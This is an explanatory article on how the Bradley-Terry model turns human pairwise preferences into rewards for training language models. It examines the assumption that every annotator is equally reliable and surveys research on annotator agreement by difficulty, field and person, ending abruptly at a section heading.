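# The Bradley-Terry assumption of equally reliable annotators, and what happens when noisy preferences all count the same

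## How does a choice between two answers become a training signal?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical formula that turns comparisons between pairs of things into a score for each thing. AI developers use it to train language models on human judgement. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The formula converts many thousands of these picks into a numerical reward, and the language model learns to write answers that get a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard formula gives every pick the same weight, whoever made it and however hard the question was.

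Developers turned to comparisons because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule. A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows such a model completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. A model that has gone through RLHF and the other later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops. Developers can teach a model some of this by having people write good answers for it to imitate, but writing is slow, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

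### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". The other replies that, as of its last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is president, and adds that political positions change and the reader should check recent sources. The annotator, the person who compares the answers, prefers the second.

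The resulting preference label consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The second answer has the right name (Zuma left office in 2018), but it is also longer and more careful in tone, and the label would be the same if the annotator had chosen it for its length alone.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is the clearest example of what happens to the label next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers on about 13,000 prompts. Then they collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, having contractors rank between four and nine answers at once to save time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so it could produce 36 labels.

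They trained a reward model on these labels. This is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the final stage, the policy, the language model that will serve users, wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored these answers in place of all the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

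### The Bradley-Terry formula

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that an annotator chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0, the two answers are equally likely to be chosen. With a large gap, one choice is nearly certain, but never completely certain.

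| Reward gap r(A) − r(B) | Chance of choosing A | Odds for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 1 to 20 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The odds in the third column are the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals the reward gap, so each additional point in the gap multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2 and the Zuma answer at −1, it predicts that about 95 annotators in 100 will choose Ramaphosa and five Zuma.

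The idea behind the formula dates to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure how people perceive qualities such as the heaviness of objects. He supposed that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a fixed value, and that a person names whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In his model, the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model fits the same account with a slightly different distribution, in which the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the logistic version's popularity to a better fit with data and easier mathematics.

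### Fitting the rewards to the labels

Nobody observes r directly. The developer searches for the reward model under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For n labels, this amounts to minimising

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The logarithm is there because the probability of many independent choices is a product, and logarithms turn a product into a sum.

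The last two columns of the table show how hard a single label pushes the reward model. This push is the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(gap). A label that contradicts a 95% prediction pushes about twenty times as hard as one that agrees with it, which hardly changes the model. The stronger push is sensible when the reward model is wrong and the annotator is right, but the loss doesn't distinguish that case from one where the annotator made a mistake.

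If 100 annotators compared the same two answers and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest when A's score was 1 higher than the other answer's. The rate of disagreement therefore determines the gap between the scores. But reward modelling hardly ever has 100 comparisons of one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public leaderboards, where people compare whole language models. There, 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, annotators compare each answer with one other answer, once. Training on a single label alone would widen the gap without limit, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

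The method still works because the reward model computes its scores from properties of the text that many answers share. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The label about South Africa therefore also changes the scores of answers to different prompts, if those answers are also long or end with advice to check the latest sources. This pooling lets a reward model score an answer that no annotator has seen, but it also means that a mistaken label can affect the scores of answers to unrelated questions.

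### Why only gaps can be learned

Adding 100 to the reward of both answers leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the predicted choices don't change either. The added amount may differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, because no set of choices between answers to the same prompt can distinguish them. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and a score of 2 for a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers average 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

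The formula fixes the size of the unit of reward. One point is the difference at which annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time. If the same people judged the same answers more erratically, say at the end of a long shift, the fitted reward gaps would shrink even though the answers had not changed.

### Training the policy without letting it drift

A policy that chased the learned reward with no restraint would soon produce answers unlike any that the annotators compared, and there the reward model's scores are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, usually the model that has learned to imitate good answers. The policy π is trained to maximise

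average reward − τ × drift.

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if training has changed nothing. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the penalty on drift also preserves variety. Without it, the best strategy is to always give the single highest-scoring answer.

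The number τ sets the price of drift, and its effect is easy to compute, because the best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Here y is an answer, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to write two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at τ = 0.1. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to only 73% agreement among annotators, but at τ = 0.1 it becomes a near-total preference in the policy.

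### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the known form of the best policy makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), became the most common alternative to the full pipeline, and it rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula. The derivation takes a few lines. Write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write answer y. Taking logarithms in the equation for the best policy and rearranging gives

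r(y) = τ s(y) + τ log Z.

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's:

r(A) − r(B) = τ (s(A) − s(B)).

Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each choice in terms of the policy itself, and hence a loss for each label:

−log σ(τ (s(chosen) − s(rejected))).

The developer trains the policy by lowering this loss directly on the preference labels. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. As with a reward model, the step is largest where the policy ranks the two answers in the wrong order. DPO removes a stage of training but interprets the labels the same way reward-model training does.

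The symbol β has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the drift penalty τ, as does most of the DPO literature. Research on annotators uses it for the reliability scale, a number that multiplies the true reward gap and expresses how closely a person's choices follow that gap, with 0 meaning a coin toss. Both numbers appear in the same place inside σ, and Liu and colleagues use β for each of them in different chapters of one survey. The developer picks DPO's β before training, usually as one value for the whole dataset. Raising it holds the policy closer to its starting point but does not make any label more trustworthy. The reliability scale depends on the people and the questions, and someone would have to estimate it.

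### From video games to the models of 2026

The Bradley-Terry model entered this line of work with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it is unclear how to write a reward for that by hand. Christiano and colleagues compared their rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They also changed the formula slightly to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT five years later has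 no such term.

Researchers had applied the method to language models by 2019, and InstructGPT made it standard. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods.

Human comparisons are now used alongside two other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers often have a program check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. This method needs neither annotators nor the Bradley-Terry formula, and much of the reinforcement learning in recent models now uses it. DeepSeek R1, for instance, learned to reason mainly from checked problems, and its developers used reward models trained on preferences in the last stage to refine its general behaviour. In the November 2026 revision of the textbook,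 Lambert assigns preference training chiefly to style and other hard-to-quantify qualities, for which no checking program exists.

The other source is AI feedback, in which a language model, instead of a person, compares the answers. It costs far less, and Lambert reports that in academic work such labels perform about as well as human ones. Yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and a contract for about $500,000 of it counts as one of the smaller ones. These companies publish little about their data, so this is a practitioner's account of the industry and doesn't measure how much the human labels add. A preference label enters the loss in the same form whether a crowdworker, a specialist or a language model made the choice.

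## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about the people who choose?

The formula that turns choices into rewards has no symbol for the person choosing. Research on human choice adds the reliability scale β:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers are 1 point apart, the better one wins 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2.

The usual Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The value 1 is harmless in itself. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a common β only sets the unit of reward. What matters is that the value is common. With a separate β for each annotator j and each question x, the equal-reliability assumption is

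β(j, x) = β for every j and every x.

The model uses the same β for every annotator and every prompt, whether a pharmacist or a first-year student is choosing, and whether the prompt is a question about drug interactions or a request for a birthday message. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the assumption as "all annotators are identical and noise is homogeneous". The formula allows for mistakes, but the predicted error rate depends only on the reward gap.

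Sun and colleagues work out a version that assumes less about individual annotators. In it, each annotator values an answer at its true reward plus a personal bias and always picks the answer they value more, so the only randomness is in who gets the question. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers has a standard logistic distribution across annotators. Some annotators can then be better than others, but the distribution must have the same spread for every prompt and every pair of answers. For example, this bias difference would have to vary as much across annotators for two birthday messages as for two answers about pharmacology.

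### Hard questions and close calls

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. One answer correctly warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and the other says it is safe. Both are fluent and equally long, and 55 in 100 annotators without medical training choose the warning. Another user asks for a birthday message to a colleague and gets two pleasant ones, and 55 in 100 annotators prefer the one with a joke.

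The Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward gap, log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2, to both pairs. This is about right for the birthday messages. The true gap between the medical answers might be 3, with annotators whose β on this question is only 0.067. Since 0.067 × 3 = 0.2, the labels look the same in both cases. A pair that people find hard to judge therefore gets the same reward gap as a pair of nearly equal quality.

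Choices depend on β and the reward gap only through their product, so ten thousand more labels from the same people would only measure the 0.2 more precisely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning some options whose true reward is already known. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β vary with the annotator's background and estimate it together with the reward. They have to fix part of the formula for β in advance, because otherwise the data could not separate reliability from reward.

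Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians behind the model, knew the problem from food tasting. If a panel cannot tell two hams apart, the hams may be identical or the tasters may have poor palates. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953), he wrote that the presence of a difference is "confounded with the presence or absence of taste acuity" in the judges. For detecting differences, he preferred three to ten good judges to a larger untried panel. He described choosing them with triangle tests, in which a taster must pick the odd one out of three samples. For consumer preferences, he recommended a large, untrained panel that represents the market. People who annotate language model responses often do both jobs in one sitting, such as checking drug advice and choosing the birthday message they like.

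### Thurstone's cases and the two pork tasters

The equal-reliability assumption combines two simplifications that Thurstone kept apart in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone gives each specimen, say a sample of handwriting, a scale value S and a dispersion d. The dispersion measures how much people's impressions of the specimen fluctuate, and it is large for an ambiguous specimen. His law is

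S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂),

where x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

Thurstone then listed five cases, most of them adding a simplification. Case I concerns one person who judges every pair many times. Case II replaces that person with a group whose members judge each pair once, and treats their judgements as one observer's. Thurstone thought this was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition. Case II required that the group not be "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen. Cases III and IV simplify the square root. Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. Thurstone accepted this for rough measurement but warned that "this assumption should not be made without experimental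 test".

Thurstone assigns dispersions to the specimens rather than the judges, so Case V, which treats the dispersions as equal, makes an assumption about the questions judges are asked. The assumption about people comes in with Case II. When dispersions differ, Case V can misestimate how far apart two specimens are. Suppose the essays in each of two pairs differ by 1 unit in quality, with uncorrelated fluctuations. If the essays in one pair have dispersions of 0.5, 92% of judges choose the better essay. If the essays in the other pair are ambiguous, with dispersions of 2, only 64% do. With every dispersion set to 1, Case V gives a separation of 2 units for the clear pair and 0.5 for the ambiguous one.

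The test Thurstone demanded was practical for his own data. His later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a method for measuring the dispersions and a criterion for deciding when Case V is adequate. But his methods need the proportion of judges who prefer each specimen to each other one, and a preference dataset that compares each pair of answers only once doesn't contain those proportions.

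The Bradley-Terry model is the logistic counterpart of Case V, but Bradley and Terry did not assume that judges agree. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) describes an example from their 1952 paper in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each taster judged each pair five times.

| Diet | Times taster 1 chose it | Times taster 2 chose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
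| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The tasters had clear but conflicting preferences, so the totals show little difference between diets. Differences as large as those in the totals would arise by chance more than half the time. Bradley and Terry also fitted separate ratings for each taster, and these described the choices better than shared ratings did, by a margin that chance would produce only about 1.4% of the time.

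Giving each taster separate ratings also allows for unequal reliability, since an erratic taster's ratings come out closer together. Reward modelling uses the same formula, but usually without separate ratings for each annotator. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the standard loss leaves out the annotator, so the reward model fits an average rater who may not match any real person.

### Where the reliability scale comes from

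The symbol β entered reward learning through a model of human behaviour called Boltzmann-rational choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to bring many kinds of feedback under one formula, from comparing two robot movements to switching the robot off. A person choosing from a set of options picks option c with probability

exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

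where the sum runs over all the options c′. With two options, this is the formula at the start of the section.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. A person's choices could fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε in many different patterns. The Boltzmann formula describes the pattern with maximum entropy, which means that it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. The value of ε determines the formula's parameter β.

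For two answers 1 point apart, a mistake loses 1 point, so ε equals the error rate. An ε of 0.27 gives β = 1, 0.10 gives β = 2.2, and 0.5 gives β = 0. Above 0.5, β is negative and the person picks the worse answer more often than not. But ε describes a particular choice. A person who falls short by 0.27 points on average when the answers are 3 points apart makes a mistake only 9% of the time, which gives β = 0.77. The derivation gives a reason to use the Boltzmann formula for each choice, but no reason to use the same β for all of them.

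*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the formula is only one of several plausible models of noisy choice, and that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limits. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that choosing a β that treats people as more reliable than they are is particularly harmful.

### What equal weight costs

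Take one annotator who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 60% of the time, on pairs where either answer is equally likely to be the better one. A label from an annotator with accuracy p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which answer is better. This comes to 0.53 bits for the 90% annotator and 0.03 for the 60% annotator, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

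The best way to combine independent labels on one pair is to weight each by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the 90% annotator and 0.41 for the 60% annotator. If one 90% annotator chooses A and five 60% annotators choose B, the weighted sum slightly favours A, which has a 54% chance of being better. With equal weights, B wins by five to one, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 1.6 in B's favour.

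These figures concern which answer is better. A reward model also has to learn by how much, and the relevant measure for that is Fisher information, which expresses how precisely the data determine an unknown quantity. A single label's information about a reward gap Δ is

β² p(1 − p), where p = σ(βΔ).

When the gap is close to zero, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 for every annotator, so one with β = 2 supplies sixteen times as much information as one with β = 0.5. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses such differences by choosing both the next conversation and the annotator to label it based on Fisher information.

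The advantage reverses for wide gaps. If the answers are 3 points apart, the annotator with β = 2 picks the better one 99.8% of the time, and such choices hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4. The annotator with β = 0.5 supplies almost four times as much information about the gap's size. Thurstone similarly argued that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 should not get equal weight, and his formula gives the 0.55 about nine times as much. His weights depended on the proportion and the number of judgements, but not on who made them.

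Equal weight in the loss does not mean equal influence on training either, since at a gap of 3 a wrong label pushes with a weight of 0.95 and a right one with 0.05. With the reliability scale in the formula, the weights become

βσ(β × gap) for a label that contradicts the reward model, and
β(1 − σ(β × gap)) for one that agrees with it.

For an annotator with β = 0.2, these values are 0.13 and 0.07. Ordinary training therefore gives this annotator's mistake about seven times the weight it would have if the developer knew the annotator's β.

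### Five ways to depart from the formula

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the factors that affect real labels. These factors can change the choice probabilities in at least five ways, and a correction for one may not help with another.

Flip noise reverses a label with a fixed probability, whatever the answers contain, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. The crowdsourcing model Crowd-BT has this form. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes it as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with the true reward and one with its negative. Annotators who sometimes choose at random also produce flip noise, but at half the rate at which they do so, since half of their random choices are right by luck. The 10% of random choices that Christiano and colleagues allowed for is therefore a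 flip rate of 5%.

A low β causes mistakes mainly on close pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) both consider this kind of error alongside label errors that do not depend on the gap. The table compares both kinds of error with the ordinary model. Each cell gives the chance of choosing the better answer, then the push from a label that contradicts a reward model with the correct gap.

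| Reward gap | Ordinary model (β = 1) | 10% of labels flipped | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73%, push 0.73 | 68%, push 0.50 | 65%, push 0.39 |
| 3 | 95%, push 0.95 | 86%, push 0.26 | 86%, push 0.51 |
| 6 | 99.8%, push 1.00 | 90%, push 0.02 | 97%, push 0.58 |

At a gap of 3, random flips and a low β produce the same choices, so they can't be distinguished from labels on such pairs. They differ on very unequal pairs, where flips still occur but mistakes from a low β become rare. If labels sometimes flip, a label that contradicts a gap of 6 is almost certainly a slip and should have almost no effect on training. If β is low, the same label is good evidence that the estimated gap is too wide.

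A majority can choose the worse answer when annotators miss part of what makes an answer good. Neither of the other two kinds of error can cause this, as long as β is positive and fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose that correctness is worth 3 points and polish 1 point, and annotators compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one. The correct answer is better by 2 points. Annotators who cannot check correctness see only the polish, so the wrong answer looks better by 1 point and 73% of them choose it. They may also be consistent and agree with one another, so a check for erratic behaviour would not catch them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this situation, which it calls partial observability.

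An annotator with a systematic bias has all the relevant information and still errs in a predictable direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people who read this description judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reference book would help an annotator who cannot check a drug interaction, but not one who makes this mistake.

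In the formula, a bias adds a term b to the gap, giving σ(r(A) − r(B) + b). In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley describes an extension of this kind for tasters influenced by which sample they try first. Sun and colleagues' version of the model also contains biases, but these average out across annotators, unlike a bias that most people share.

The remaining departure is a difference of values, which involves no mistake. Both pork tasters may have reported their preferences accurately, yet no single set of rewards describes them both. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that the mix of preferences in a population cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. For example, suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent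 and chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because indifferent people would rank B first a third of the time and the divided people never would.

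## How much does annotator accuracy vary with difficulty, field and person?

The equal-reliability assumption would do little harm if all annotators were about equally accurate on every comparison. Preference datasets seldom show whether they are, because they contain no correct answers to check against. Developers can still count how often two annotators make the same choice, so most published figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

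### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, roughly the same rate as researchers on an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to turn away applicants for this work if they matched the researchers' choices less than 75% of the time.

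Agreement was lower for Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset, one of the most widely used public datasets. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online judged pairs from the dataset and matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Because chance alone produces some agreement, researchers often report a corrected figure, κ (kappa):

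κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The statistic κ measures agreement between annotators, and is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.43.

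Other recent measurements of annotator agreement range widely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. κ was 0.27 for MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reported values above 0.8 for general questions, science, code and other languages.

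That jump doesn't mean that annotators had become twice as accurate, because the figure depends partly on which pairs a developer keeps and how annotators use the scale. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that one vendor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give strong judgements instead of hedged ones.

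Raw agreement percentages can overstate how reliable raters are. In *Play Favorites* (2025), specially trained in-house raters scored answers, and all three gave the same score 81% of the time. But the scores were heavily skewed towards a few values, and raters who nearly always give the same score will often agree even if they don't read carefully.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing 150 pairs of research proposals gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they named opposite winners only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreement was about whether either proposal was better. An interface that forces a choice would turn some judgments that a pair was tied into contradictory preference labels.

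### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that two annotators each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% then implies an accuracy of 84%. But annotators with quite different abilities would produce the same rate:

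| What the annotators do | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Are right 84% of the time on every question | 73% | 84% |
| Are always right on 46% of questions and toss a coin on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| Are always right on 36%, all make the same mistake on 10%, and toss a coin on the rest | 73% | 63% |

A developer who sees only the 73% can't tell whether accuracy is even across questions or concentrated in half of them, and can't see mistakes that every annotator makes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on annotation projects. They warn that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept or all follow an ambiguous instruction the same way.

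*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that annotators wrongly flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, because the text looked harmful on the surface. They did so even though they had detailed written definitions of harmful content, with rules for deciding each case. Adding annotators with the same habit would raise confidence in the wrong label.

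Researchers can separate the causes of error only by collecting several labels for each item, including repeats by the same person. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a framework for this, borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. Their basic model is

observed label = true label + item error + annotator error + momentary error.

They give the example of people who mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. An ambiguous claim about coffee curing depression can mislead everybody, which is item error. A person without medical knowledge may wrongly reject a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures each time they see it, which is annotator error. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still mark that claim false when tired or distracted.

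Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found all the kinds of variation they had proposed. But the basic model adds the errors together, so it has no separate term for a person who is good at one subject and poor at another. Such a term matters when a pharmacist and a student judge the same answer about drug interactions.

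### Difficulty

Researchers can measure accuracy directly when they know the right answer in advance. *PlaylistEval* (2026) contains pairs of answers to questions about very long videos, built so that one answer is better. Three annotators judged each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their individual choices matched the intended answer. The majority picked the intended answer for 147 pairs. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), native English speakers recruited online were right only about 69% of the time when deciding whether "they" was singular or plural.

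The pronoun and video tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that difficulty depends heavily on what an annotator has to find unaided, and much less on how complicated the subject sounds. A question about a day of video sounds harder than one about a pronoun, but in *PlaylistEval*, software found the moments relevant to each part of the question, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. Even with this help, the annotators took a median of 7 to 11 minutes.

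When there is no right answer, researchers can check whether people repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

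If a person's two choices are independent draws with the same probabilities, the agreement formula applies here too, and 68% agreement implies that a person picks the answer they usually prefer about 80% of the time. These people were judging answers to questions they had asked about their own lives, so a lack of expertise can hardly explain the other 20%.

The same study offers some evidence that close calls are less reliable. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" stood by it in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

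Obvious signs that a pair is difficult, such as closely matched models, work badly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, sorted the MultiPref pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the answers. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' for 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. A weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, so the gap between models is a crude measure of how hard a pair is to judge. Even so, assigning higher reliability to pairs from unequal models would have gained nothing here. Statistical methods can instead estimate difficulty from the labels themselves, but they require further assumptions.

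### Field

The experts who compared research reports agreed more in some fields than in others, with κ of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. With two options, that corresponds to agreement of roughly 75% in law and 67% in the arts. The order makes sense, because a reader can check a statement about a regulation more easily than a judgement about a painting. But the range is fairly small, and κ here measures agreement among experts. Annotators without legal training might agree just as often about the law and be wrong more often.

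Measuring what specialists add requires specialists and general annotators to judge the same pairs. Few public datasets allow this comparison. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 was released with averaged scores and no annotator identities. MultiPref does allow it, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs, and Jha used it to compare the two groups.

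The result depends on how one handles disagreements within a group. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The true rate of disagreement between the groups may well be higher across the whole dataset, since pairs on which each group agrees internally are probably easier.

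Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, an older collection of human judgements. The benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable pairs.

Hiring one group of annotators instead of the other reverses at least one label in eleven, even on pairs where each group is sure of itself. These reversals don't show that the experts were correct, because nobody knows the right answers in either dataset. The two experts also often disagreed with each other, so expertise did not bring consensus.

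Jha found the same order when ranking the six models in MultiPref by expert labels and by crowd labels, because these reversals largely cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual labels, not averages, so Jha conjectures that the differences would still affect it.

Reliability can vary a lot within one field, such as medicine. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had psychiatric clinicians write 203 questions about everyday practice. For each of the 146 questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring, the clinicians wrote one correct answer and had a colleague verify it. The other 57 are deliberately ambiguous and cover triage and record-keeping, such as whether to admit a patient against their will.

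Eight clinicians rated the validity of each possible answer to these 57 questions from 0 to 100. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected scale like κ, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 across questions. Lamparth and colleagues kept the questions with low agreement because they regard most of these differences as legitimate. Some clinicians accept several courses of action where others accept one.

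A developer who gave "medicine" a single reliability scale would therefore treat questions with settled answers the same as questions on which competent psychiatrists disagree. Hiring specialists can reduce mistakes on the settled questions, but on the ambiguous ones a single specialist's preference label records just one of several defensible opinions.

### Person

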